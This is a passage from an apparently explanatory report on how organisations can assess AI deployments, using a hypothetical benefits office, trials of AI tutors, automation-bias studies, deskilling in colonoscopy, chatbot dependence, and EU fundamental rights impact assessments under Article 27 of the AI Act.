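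To isolate the AI's effect, researchers have to compare it with similar practice without it. Oreopoulos and Low found that the program's gains were similar to those earlier studies had estimated for Khan Academy alone. In a companion experiment that gave only some students an AI tutor, the tutor improved accuracy on the next question, but its effect on a test a week later was small and imprecisely estimated. The program costs about $15 per student per year, while intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars, so even a small gain may be worth paying for. But if most of that gain comes from the practice, the district might get nearly all of it without the AI.

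Human tutors are another possible baseline. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutoring with human tutoring and with no tutoring for the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school, and found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains. Gains counted as equivalent if they differed by less than 0.25 standard deviations of students' gains, so the result rules out a large difference but not a small one. This is encouraging for students who would otherwise pay a tutor, but the comparison with no tutoring is the relevant one for students who would otherwise study alone.

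A single trial with a single baseline can produce more than one fair estimate of the benefit. The Tennessee figure of 0.06 to 0.08 SD is an average over all students assigned to the program, including those who later left the remedial sessions because their scores had improved. The estimate for a full year of participation in the second year is 0.14 SD. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan, who founded the organization that makes the tutor, chose the larger figure to "anchor on." That figure is a fair estimate for a student who takes part all year, but a district that budgets for every student it enrolls should use the smaller one.

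### What drug regulators do

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to weigh benefit against risk whenever a company applies to sell a new drug. It uses a grid, which it explains in the FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023). The grid has four rows:

1. the condition that the drug treats
2. the current treatment options
3. the drug's benefit
4. its risks and how to manage them

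In each row of the grid, reviewers write the evidence and its uncertainties in one column and their conclusions and reasons in another. They then write an overall conclusion on whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The FDA calls this a "structured, qualitative approach," and it produces no total score.

Written reasons suit the task because the same risk can be acceptable for one drug and unacceptable for another. The FDA may tolerate a serious side effect in a drug for a deadly disease that has no other treatment, but is less likely to do so if patients have safer options. Anyone who disputes the decision can look for the row where they disagree with the reviewers. The drawback is that two careful reviewers can reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence and have no formula to settle their disagreement.

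An AI deployer could borrow much of this. In the row on current treatments, reviewers have to describe the baseline. The FDA also considers how large the benefit is, how long it lasts, which patients it helps most and whether it matters to them. If a company has tested a drug together with other treatments, reviewers consider how much of the benefit is due to the drug. The Tennessee district likewise has to work out how much of any benefit is due to Khanmigo and how much to the practice software.

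The FDA also looks for ways to improve the balance before it refuses a drug. It may approve the drug only for patients in whom the benefits outweigh the risks, or only at a lower dose. The benefits office could similarly limit its model to simple applications.

AI deployers usually lack the evidence to fill in the grid. US law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works before a company can sell it, and companies run controlled trials to provide it. A buyer of AI often has only the seller's test results and a pilot with no comparison group. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes how little such evidence can establish. Students in Arizona who regularly used an AI math tutor called Goblins scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used it less or not at all, but the regular users may have been more motivated.

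The FDA has other advantages. Its reviewers don't work for the company that makes the drug, and it can require further studies after approval. An approved drug also stays largely the same, while a software company may update its model at any time, as Google did during the Sierra Leone trial.

Holding every chatbot to the standard of evidence used for drugs would be excessive, but some deployers could run their own trials. The Sierra Leone trial took about two months, and the Maryland trial took a semester. Barshay reports that the Maryland provost, Jennifer King Rice, asked for the study before offering the assistant to all 40,000 students.

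The benefits office could randomly choose which applications caseworkers handle with the model. It would need about 8,000 applications in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrong decisions from 6% to 5%. At 400 applications a day, that would take about two months. The main expense would be rechecking all 16,000 files to find out which decisions were wrong. A smaller trial would be enough to measure the time saved, so an office may get a precise estimate of that but only a rough estimate of the change in wrong decisions.

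### The hours saved at the benefits office

Suppose the trial shows that the model cuts handling time by 10 minutes per application. Over 100,000 applications a year, that saves about 16,700 hours, roughly the work of ten full-time caseworkers. This impressive figure leaves out most of what the head of the office needs to know.

She should first check what the 10 minutes include. If the trial timed only the first decision, it left out the hours that other staff spend on appeals and on correcting mistakes. Training, technical support and audits also take time, and the license costs money. The benefit also depends on the baseline. If a shorter application form would save seven minutes without any AI, adding the model might save only three more, or 5,000 hours a year.

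The figure also doesn't show who benefits. The office could use the saved hours to cut its budget, clear a backlog or spend longer on difficult cases, and only the last two would help applicants much. Even then, someone whose file sits for three weeks until a medical report arrives won't notice that a caseworker handled it 10 minutes faster.

Saving staff time can also make the service worse, and counting only the hours saved would miss this. *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026) describes a trial with 193 teachers at a chain of private schools in Turkey. Teachers without the new AI assistant were free to use other AI tools, which blurs the comparison. Still, students whose teachers had the assistant found their classes less interesting and less enjoyable. Their exam results did not change on average, but fell among students of teachers who had been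 weaker to begin with.

The benefits office's most important omission is the effect on errors, which depends on how many of the model's mistakes caseworkers catch. If the share of wrong decisions fell from 6% to 5%, the office would save the staff time and make 1,000 fewer mistakes a year. If the share rose to 7%, the office would make 1,000 more mistakes a year, or one for about every 17 hours of staff time saved. Some of those mistakes would leave an eligible family without money for rent, a harm that the office's count of hours would not include.

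## Asking whether people will rely on the system too much

The model can add mistakes at the benefits office or prevent them, depending on what caseworkers do when it gives them a wrong recommendation. Accepting a wrong recommendation is the most familiar form of overreliance. The term also covers depending on a system in ways that harm the user, such as forgetting how to do the work or becoming attached to a chatbot.

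### What ALTAI's questions can reveal

ALTAI, by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, first asks whether the system could affect human autonomy "by generating over-reliance by end-users," and whether the organization has "procedures to avoid" this. It later asks whether the system risks "creating human attachment, stimulating addictive behaviour, or manipulating user behaviour," and whether the organization took measures against each of these risks. It also asks whether the people who oversee the system have had specific training.

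An organization can truthfully answer yes to every follow-up question without measuring anything, because the questions are all about process. The benefits office can say it has a procedure if it adds a line to its staff manual telling caseworkers to use their own judgment, and that it has training if it runs a half-hour course. Both answers would still be true if caseworkers approved every recommendation without opening the file. A yes to the opening questions doesn't distinguish a dangerous system from a harmless one, because almost any system that gives advice "could" lead to overreliance.

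The questions also group problems that need different measurements. A caseworker can accept a wrong recommendation on the model's first day. Losing a skill takes longer and shows only when the person has to work without the system. Emotional dependence can harm someone even if everything the chatbot tells them is correct. Manipulation is a fault in how the system steers people, not in how much they trust it. A chatbot that discouraged applicants from appealing would be manipulative even if each applicant used it only once. The office could test for that by comparing how many people appeal with and without the chatbot.

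### From the catch rate to the number of wrong decisions

For wrong recommendations, a short formula connects the model's error rate to the errors that remain after review:

joint error = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Here, e is the model's error rate, c is the catch rate, and f is the share of correct outputs that reviewers overturn by mistake. The first half of the formula counts the model's errors that get past the reviewer, and the second half counts the errors the reviewer introduces.

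The benefits office's model is wrong in 8% of cases, which is 8,000 of the 100,000 applications a year. If caseworkers never overturn a correct recommendation (f = 0) and catch 75% of the wrong ones, 2,000 wrong decisions remain. If they catch only 10%, 7,200 remain. Caseworkers make 6,000 wrong decisions a year without the model, so using it could prevent 4,000 mistakes or add 1,200. It reduces mistakes only if caseworkers catch more than 25% of its wrong recommendations.

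In practice f is rarely zero, and even a small value matters because most recommendations are correct. Overturning 2% of the 92,000 correct ones would add 1,840 wrong decisions:

| Catch rate | Wrong decisions a year if f = 0 | Wrong decisions a year if f = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7,200 | 9,040 |
| 25% | 6,000 | 7,840 |
| 48% | 4,160 | 6,000 |
| 75% | 2,000 | 3,840 |

The break-even catch rate rises from 25% to 48%. If caseworkers overturned more than about 6.5% of correct recommendations, the office would do worse with the model even if they caught every mistake. Telling staff to be more suspicious can therefore make results worse, because they may overturn more correct recommendations as well as catch more mistakes.

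The formula assumes that a caseworker who catches a mistake replaces it with the right decision. It also treats all mistakes alike. The office should work out the figures separately for wrong refusals and wrong approvals, since caseworkers may be better at spotting one than the other.

### What professionals do with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to favor a system's output over evidence that contradicts it. Researchers measure it by deliberately giving people wrong advice.

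Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) ran the test most like the benefits office, described in *LLMs in social services*. They recruited 125 nonprofit caseworkers in Los Angeles whose jobs include helping people apply for food benefits. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the rules for those benefits. The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to work alone and 94 to see a chatbot's suggestion with each question. They controlled how many suggestions were wrong, from none to 21.

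To measure the effect of a wrong suggestion, the researchers compared answers on 35 questions that had appeared with one. Caseworkers got these questions right 38% of the time when working alone, 72.9% with a correct suggestion, and 18.5% with a wrong one. In the formula, c was about 18.5% and f about 27%. Wrong suggestions also cut accuracy on the easiest questions, from 75% for caseworkers working alone to 29.7%, so difficulty doesn't explain the whole effect.

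Even so, the chatbot raised average accuracy on the whole test from 49% to 70%. The formula shows how both findings can be true. If a chatbot were wrong on a fifth of those 35 questions, caseworkers using it would be wrong about 38% of the time, compared with 62% on their own. The benefits office has much less to gain, because its caseworkers already decide 94% of applications correctly. With a catch rate of 18.5%, it would make 6,520 wrong decisions a year even if f were zero, which is more than it makes now. But the office shouldn't assume its own catch rate would be the same, because the questions were deliberately hard, the participants cover a dozen or more programs, and the researchers had asked them not to look anything up.

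The caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy also had almost no relationship to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). Asking staff how much they trust a system is therefore a weak substitute for counting how often they rely on it. Similarly, participants in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, reported less trust in the incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them.

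Training doesn't remove the problem either. A 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, included 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. A hospital that employed these doctors could have answered yes to ALTAI's question about training. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the doctors offered error-free advice. Every doctor was offered AI advice, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

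Experience gives some protection against relying on AI too much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the rating was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

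Studies of pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, have found much smaller effects. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which pathologists worked both with and without a model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and 12 readings met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong output. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology experiment, found automation bias in about 7% of cases.

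Studies of overreliance probably disagree partly because of how researchers run the tests. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, who had no stake in the task and good reason to hurry. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker when experts did realistic work.

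The effort of checking matters too. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggested labels and were less likely to correct a wrong one if doing so took extra work. A pathologist has the tissue image in view, while a caseworker may have to search a long file or look up an obscure rule. The benefits office therefore can't assume that its caseworkers will catch the same share of errors as reviewers in a hospital, or even in another benefits program.

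### Planting errors in ordinary work

The office could replace ALTAI's question about procedures with "Under a normal workload, what share of planted errors do caseworkers correct, and what share of correct recommendations do they overturn?"

The office tests for over-reliance by putting wrong recommendations into the normal flow of files and counting how many of them caseworkers correct. Software has to hold those files back so that no planted error reaches an applicant. Caseworkers should know that these tests happen, but not which files are used.

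In *EduPanel*, a study of an AI system that scores teaching videos, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) replaced some of the system's scores with false ones and had 12 people with teaching experience review them. The reviewers knew that the system could be wrong but not that anyone had altered its scores. They disagreed with 44% of the false scores and 10% of the system's correct ones. They caught 55% of the false scores that were four points off on a five-point scale, but only 29% of those two points off. An office that tests its reviewers with absurd mistakes will therefore overestimate how many real errors they catch, and it would do better to reuse mistakes that the system made during the trial.

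The 44% are reviewers who said they disagreed with a score, which is easier than correcting it. The benefits office should count an error as caught only if the final decision is correct.

The number of planted errors also matters. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which is about checking AI output where mistakes have serious consequences, notes that human inspectors miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In the Pakistani trial, half of the recommendations in the flawed group were wrong, which might have made an attentive doctor suspicious. The model gets about 32 of the office's roughly 400 daily applications wrong. Planting five more errors a day would hardly change how often caseworkers see one, and would yield 100 planted errors in 20 working days. If caseworkers corrected 75 of them, the true catch rate would probably be between about 66% and 83%, well above either break-even point.

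Finding the same number of natural errors would mean rechecking about 1,250 files. To estimate f, the office can recheck just the recommendations that caseworkers overturned, which are far fewer.

Some of the test should take place when the office is busy. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure made automation bias more severe but not more frequent. The experiment had few cases of automation bias, so it could have missed a change in frequency.

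The office should also repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the model. Suppose an update halves the model's error rate to 4%, but caseworkers who now see fewer mistakes become less watchful and catch only 40% of them instead of 75%. Wrong decisions would then rise from 2,000 to 2,400 a year.

### Warnings, explanations and pauses

If the catch rate is too low, the office can try to raise it. The usual suggestions are to warn people, explain the output, or make them stop and think.

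A general warning that the system can make mistakes is easy to add, but Gosciak and colleagues note that earlier research found limited evidence that such warnings work. They can also reduce people's trust in correct suggestions, which raises f. Warnings about particular cases are more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and an accuracy rating from three other AI models. Those doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

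The trial can't show how much of the gain came from the traffic light and how much from the general accuracy figure. The method also requires running three more models on every case. These models may make the same mistakes as the first, and a green light on a wrong recommendation could make a doctor less careful than no light would.

Explanations have had mixed results. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases. Some worked alone, and the rest received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats:

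- When GPT-4 gave a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, radiologists followed its wrong diagnoses 25% to 31% of the time.
- When it set out its reasoning step by step, they followed wrong diagnoses 30% of the time.
- When it listed five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, they followed a wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time.

Here the list seems to have made a wrong first choice more convincing, which is surprising because doctors often consider several possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too soon.

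Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, 12.2 percentage points above those who worked alone. But doctors followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with a bare diagnosis, which gives little support to Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, against 75%). Among only the cases where it was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning made no significant difference. The explanations also took more reading because they were about three times as long as the bare diagnoses.

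A forced pause makes people think before they accept an AI's answer. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that designs like this, such as making people wait for the answer or make their own decision first, can reduce overreliance. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. At the benefits office, a one-minute pause on every application would take about 1,700 hours a year, a tenth of the time the model saves.

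Asking caseworkers to decide before they see the recommendation would take much longer, but it may protect them better. The reviewers in the study by Dong and colleagues scored every video on their own before they saw the system's scores. They rarely changed their minds afterwards, and only about 11 of their 312 ratings on the planted errors moved toward the false score. The study had no comparison group that saw the system's scores first, so it can't prove that the order was the reason. Reviewers who rarely change their minds also get little benefit from correct advice.

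Another option is to show the model's output only when its confidence is fairly high. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, which in medicine means missing a condition the patient has.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested whether checking more thoroughly catches more errors, using an AI reviewer in place of a person. The reviewer checked financial statements with planted errors and could look up a limited number of lines. It caught 32% of the errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. People may not behave the same way, but they also have to choose between spending more time checking and missing more errors.

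Suppose that reading the whole file takes a caseworker 10 more minutes and raises the catch rate from 25% to 75%. That would prevent four wrong decisions in every 100 applications, and preventing each one would take about four hours of work. The extra reading would also use up the 10 minutes that the model saves, so the model would save no staff time but would prevent 4,000 mistakes a year. That might be a good reason to buy it, but it isn't the reason the salesperson gave.

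### Losing the skill to work without it

Reviewers need to be able to do the work themselves to catch a high share of the model's mistakes. If caseworkers gradually forget the rules because the model applies them, they will miss more of its mistakes, and the office will struggle if it has to turn the model off. The office can measure this loss of skill by having caseworkers work without the model from time to time and comparing the results with their work from before they had it.

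Some of the best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. A standard measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Four Polish centers introduced AI software in late 2021 and used it in some examinations but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI, 795 from the three months before the software arrived and 648 from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the fall.

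Something else might explain the drop. The study was observational, and the patients in the two periods differed in sex and in how many had sedation. The researchers adjusted for these differences, but others may remain. Zhou also points out that the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what doctors find. The average number of adenomas per examination fell too, but not significantly in statistical terms, and there was no change for advanced adenomas.

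A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimeters. Among experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Among inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors' final rate was no better than their rate before the AI.

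Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. Their trial also does not rule out a real decline, because the confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points, almost as large as the one in Poland.

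A longer study by Okumura and colleagues is more reassuring. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on the study, reports that unaided detection did not decline over three years of AI use, and that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. But the study took place at a single center, and its team included developers of the AI system.

Loss of skill also affects the baseline. Budzyń and colleagues raised the possibility that some earlier trials made AI look better than it was, because the doctors working without it had already lost skill by using it. The benefits office could make the same mistake. If the caseworkers' unaided error rate rose from 6% to 8%, a system with a joint error rate of 7% would look like an improvement, although applicants were better off before the office adopted it. The office should keep using the original 6% as its baseline.

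To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6% to 8%, it would need to recheck about 2,500 unaided decisions from before the model and 2,500 from later. Each batch is about six days of applications. Regular unaided work might also help caseworkers keep their skills, but neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study tested that.

### Becoming attached to a chatbot

Measuring emotional dependence requires asking about users' lives as well as the quality of the chatbot's answers. Useful signs include trying and failing to use the chatbot less, feeling distressed when it is unavailable, and seeing friends less than before. Hours of use alone are a poor measure, since a translator may work with a chatbot all day without becoming emotionally attached to it.

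In 2025 researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a four-week randomized trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT every day. They varied whether people typed or spoke to it and what they talked about. People who used it more each day tended to report more loneliness and emotional dependence and less contact with other people. But the researchers didn't control how much each person used it, so lonely people may have talked to it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one made people better or worse off.

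The model that recommends decisions to caseworkers carries little of this risk. The risk is higher for a chatbot that applicants can message at night about their money worries, and higher still if the chatbot has a name and remembers those worries. ALTAI has a separate question on whether a system simulates social interaction, and using the answer is a sensible way to decide who needs to investigate further.

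An office that answers yes could replace the question about "measures" with this one: "After three months, what share of regular users say they have tried to cut down and couldn't?" It could test whether the chatbot changes users' loneliness or social contact by opening the service to randomly chosen applicants first and comparing them with those still waiting. It should also ask the supplier how use is spread across people, because the average can be modest even if a few people talk to the chatbot for hours every day.

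## Asking about harm to society and to rights

An AI system can also harm people who never use it. ALTAI covers this under its sixth requirement, societal and environmental well-being, with 16 questions about the environment, work and skills, and society or democracy. The High-Level Expert Group on AI includes future generations and "other sentient beings" among those whose interests count.

### Who could know the answers

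The environmental questions are whether the system could harm the environment, whether the organization has a way to evaluate this, and what it is doing to reduce any harm. The benefits office can't measure the model's energy use because the model runs on someone else's computers, but the supplier can. If each application took 3 watt-hours, 100,000 applications a year would take 300 kilowatt-hours, about a month's electricity for a typical European household. Training the model also takes energy, and the supplier would have to choose how to divide that among its customers. The office can get these answers before deployment if it makes them a condition of the contract.

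The questions on work include whether the organization consulted workers and their representatives in advance, whether workers understand what the system can't do, and whether they could lose skills. Managers already know some of the answers. If the model saves the work of ten caseworkers, the head of the office will decide whether ten people lose their jobs, so she doesn't have to predict it. Caseworkers know better than she does which parts of the job would change. Loss of skill is harder to foresee, and the studies of colonoscopy had conflicting results on it even after doctors had used AI for months.

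The questions on society are the hardest to answer. One is whether the system could have a negative impact on "society at large or democracy," and another is whether the organization took measures to ensure that the system does not harm democracy. The expert group's examples include fake news and dividing the electorate, but a system for administering benefits can also have political effects. The Dutch government resigned in January 2021 after its tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm. An official filling in a checklist years earlier could have foreseen the wrong accusations but could hardly have foreseen the resignation. Researchers who have studied similar systems might know which effects are plausible, though not how likely they are in a new case.

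### A supplier that could not answer them

In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), Borg, Bronson and colleagues applied ALTAI to SMIRK, a prototype that brakes a car to avoid hitting pedestrians. When its radar detects a likely collision within four seconds, a neural network checks a camera image for a pedestrian, and the system brakes if the network finds one. The researchers imagined that a supplier, Company X, was developing SMIRK for a carmaker. Two of them drafted the answers, two others helped revise them with ethics in mind, and four colleagues from industry checked the result.

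Borg and colleagues found most of ALTAI applicable, but marked all 16 questions on society and the environment "not applicable," both for SMIRK and for driver assistance in general. They considered the effects marginal and indirect. Driver assistance might speed up the arrival of self-driving vehicles, which might put truck drivers out of work or reduce accidents and the number of vehicles. They concluded that a supplier can't address such questions alone, and recommended versions of ALTAI for particular industries and stages of development.

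Their conclusion is reasonable for truck drivers' jobs, but less so for energy. In one planned version of SMIRK, every car would retrain its neural network overnight, and Company X could measure how much electricity that would take.

"Not applicable" also doesn't distinguish a question that has no bearing on the system from one that somebody else has to answer. A better form would have the supplier name who should answer it. Borg and colleagues did this for overreliance on automated driving, which they thought suppliers and carmakers should address together. Company X is imaginary, so the study can't show whether a real supplier and carmaker would work together on the problem or each leave it to the other.

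### Harms that no single form can show

Some harms don't show up in any one organization's answers, even honest ones. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified person is one in ten billion (0.1 to the tenth power). If they all use the same model and it errs on the same people, the chance is 10%, though each employer's form still shows the same 10% error rate.

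The difference is easier to see with 100,000 qualified people who apply to all ten employers:

| Employers that wrongly reject a person | People, if errors are independent | People, if all ten share the same errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34,868 | 90,000 |
| One | 38,742 | 0 |
| Two to nine | 26,390 | 0 |
| All ten | Almost certainly 0 | 10,000 |

The employers make 100,000 wrong rejections either way. With the shared model, more people are never wrongly rejected, but 10,000 qualified people get no offer from anyone. Most people need only one job, so rejecting one person ten times does much more harm than rejecting ten people once each.

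Improving the model may not solve the problem. If the shared model wrongly rejected only 5% of qualified applicants, the total number of mistakes would halve and every employer's form would look better. But 5,000 people would still be shut out of all ten jobs. If ten less accurate employers made independent mistakes, practically nobody would be rejected by all ten.

If nine employers shared the model and the tenth made errors independently, the share of qualified applicants rejected by all ten would fall from 10% to 1%. If five shared it and five decided independently, that figure would fall to one in a million. But human recruiters aren't fully independent either, because they often look for the same qualifications and may share prejudices, so the right baseline is how often they already reject the same people.

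Harms can also add up without any shared errors. If 50 benefits offices each cut ten jobs, each office's form would show ten lost jobs, but 500 caseworkers would be looking for similar work at about the same time.

The supplier can notice shared errors more easily than any employer can, because it knows who its customers are. A deployer could ask it, "How many of the other organizations our applicants depend on use this model?" and then ask itself, "If the model rejects someone, can they get a decision made another way?" Similarly, *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) recommends that organizations identify alternatives, dependencies and exit options before deployment.

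### What Article 27 requires

A fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) covers how a system could affect rights such as privacy and equal treatment, which is a narrower focus than ALTAI's questions about society. ALTAI recommends doing a FRIA before using its checklist and has sample questions on discrimination, children's rights, data protection, and freedom of expression and assembly. Following that recommendation is voluntary, but Article 27 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires some deployers to do a FRIA.

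Under the text of the article in RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, a deployer must describe:

- how it will use the system in its work
- how long and how often it will use it
- which people and groups the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how people will oversee the system
- what it will do if the harm happens, including how people can complain

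The duty applies to public bodies and to private organizations that provide public services, for most uses the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Recital 96* lists education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples. Banks and insurers also have to do a FRIA if they use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

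A benefits office in the EU would therefore need one. The ten employers in the example probably wouldn't if they were ordinary private companies, even though the Act classes AI for screening job applicants as high-risk.

The deployer has to do the assessment before it first uses the system and send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. Article 27 doesn't require the deployer to wait for approval, show that the benefits outweigh the harms, or refuse a system that carries a serious risk. In similar cases, the deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on the developer's own assessment. This saves work, but deployers that rely on the same assessment will also share its omissions.

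*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights (2025)* argues that Article 27 assesses the impact on rights only indirectly. A deployer has to list risks of harm to people but doesn't have to go through the rights one by one. The benefits office could list "late payments" without considering whether they mostly affect disabled applicants and so also raise a question of discrimination.

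The duty was supposed to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed it with an amending law published on July 24, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The new date is December 2, 2027 (Council of the EU, 2026). Systems already in use by then generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but systems for public authorities have to comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. If the benefits office started using its model in early 2027 and made no major changes, it could have more than three years before it had to comply.

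The official form isn't final either. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* announced a draft on November 16, 2026, with comments open until January 15, 2027. The Commission also invited deployers to test the draft on their own systems. Deployers will have to use the template once it is final.

Some organizations have already started assessing effects on fundamental rights without guidelines. In *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026), an interview study, one participant had used an existing method for assessing rights and algorithms but said "there is no accepted methodology" and was waiting for guidelines. Another worried that assessing fundamental rights could mean "invading some other team's scope."

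*A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, offers public authorities a five-phase process. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 of the Act sets a minimum standard for public bodies, so national governments may be able to require stricter scrutiny.

### Rating each right separately

A more direct method is to select the rights that a system could affect and rate the risk to each. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) sets out such a method for researchers who apply for EU funding. The European Commission's research department published this expert note in May 2026, with a notice that it "does not constitute official EU guidance."

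*Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method in which an assessor rates the risk to each right as low, medium, high or very high. The rating depends on how likely and how serious the harm is, how many people are at risk, and how hard the harm would be to repair. The method uses no numbers and doesn't average the results across rights.

Mantelero also explains why the data protection assessments that many organizations already do are not enough. In theory they cover other rights too, but in practice assessors give those rights limited attention and justify their decisions in terms of data protection. At the benefits office, assessors could confirm that the model stores medical records securely but miss that it wrongly refuses people with unusual medical conditions.

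The Catalan Data Protection Authority, a regulator in Spain, released free software for this kind of assessment on October 7, 2026. As Rijo (2026), in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*, describes it, the user:

1. describes the system
2. selects the rights it could affect
3. gives four risk ratings for each right
4. enters the safeguards, after which the program recalculates the residual risk

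Mantelero also led the group that developed the Catalan method, so its similarity to the Commission's expert note is not independent support for the approach. The Catalan authority presented its method in January 2025 with four real cases. Politecnico di Torino, Mantelero's university, reported that these cases showed assessors could avoid long checklists.

*DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a form that combines a data protection assessment with a fundamental rights impact assessment, has a table for each step of the risk rating. Probability and exposure determine the likelihood of harm, while gravity and the effort needed to reverse the harm determine its severity. Likelihood and severity then determine the overall risk.

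Keeping the four ratings separate helps show what a safeguard changes. If a second caseworker at the benefits office checks every refusal, wrong refusals become less likely but no less serious. A faster appeal makes wrong refusals easier to reverse but no less likely. Recording only "risk reduced from high to medium" would lose this information.

The ratings are still judgments. The Catalan authority warns that the results depend on what the organization enters, so a team that underestimates a risk will get a reassuring report. The software runs entirely on the user's computer, which protects confidential information but prevents the program from detecting that several organizations have assessed the same model.

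The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, published a method called HUDERIA in 2024. Its assessors also consider how probable a harm is, how grave it is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can reverse it. HUDERIA covers democracy and the rule of law as well as individual rights, and includes consulting the people a system may affect.

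Asking about scale, gravity and reversibility separately keeps the number of people from dominating the assessment. Suppose one fault in the benefits model delays payment to 1,000 people by three weeks, and another leads to the eviction of 50 families. The office can later pay everyone what it owes, and most of those paid late will recover, but it can't give the evicted families back their homes. An assessor who counted only the people affected would still fix the delay first.

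### Are the answers just speculation?

Even with detailed ratings, questions about society are open to the objection that they invite speculation. A team can write almost anything about democracy or the future of work, and nobody can prove it wrong before deployment. In the driver-assistance study, lost jobs and fewer accidents were both plausible, and Company X had no way to test either. Such answers take up time that the team could spend on errors it can measure. They can also do harm if a vague fear stops a useful system or a well-written paragraph makes a dangerous one look safe.

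The objection is strong, but less so if the deployer consults the people affected, if someone assesses the whole sector, and if the deployer later checks its predictions against what happened.

#### Consulting the people affected

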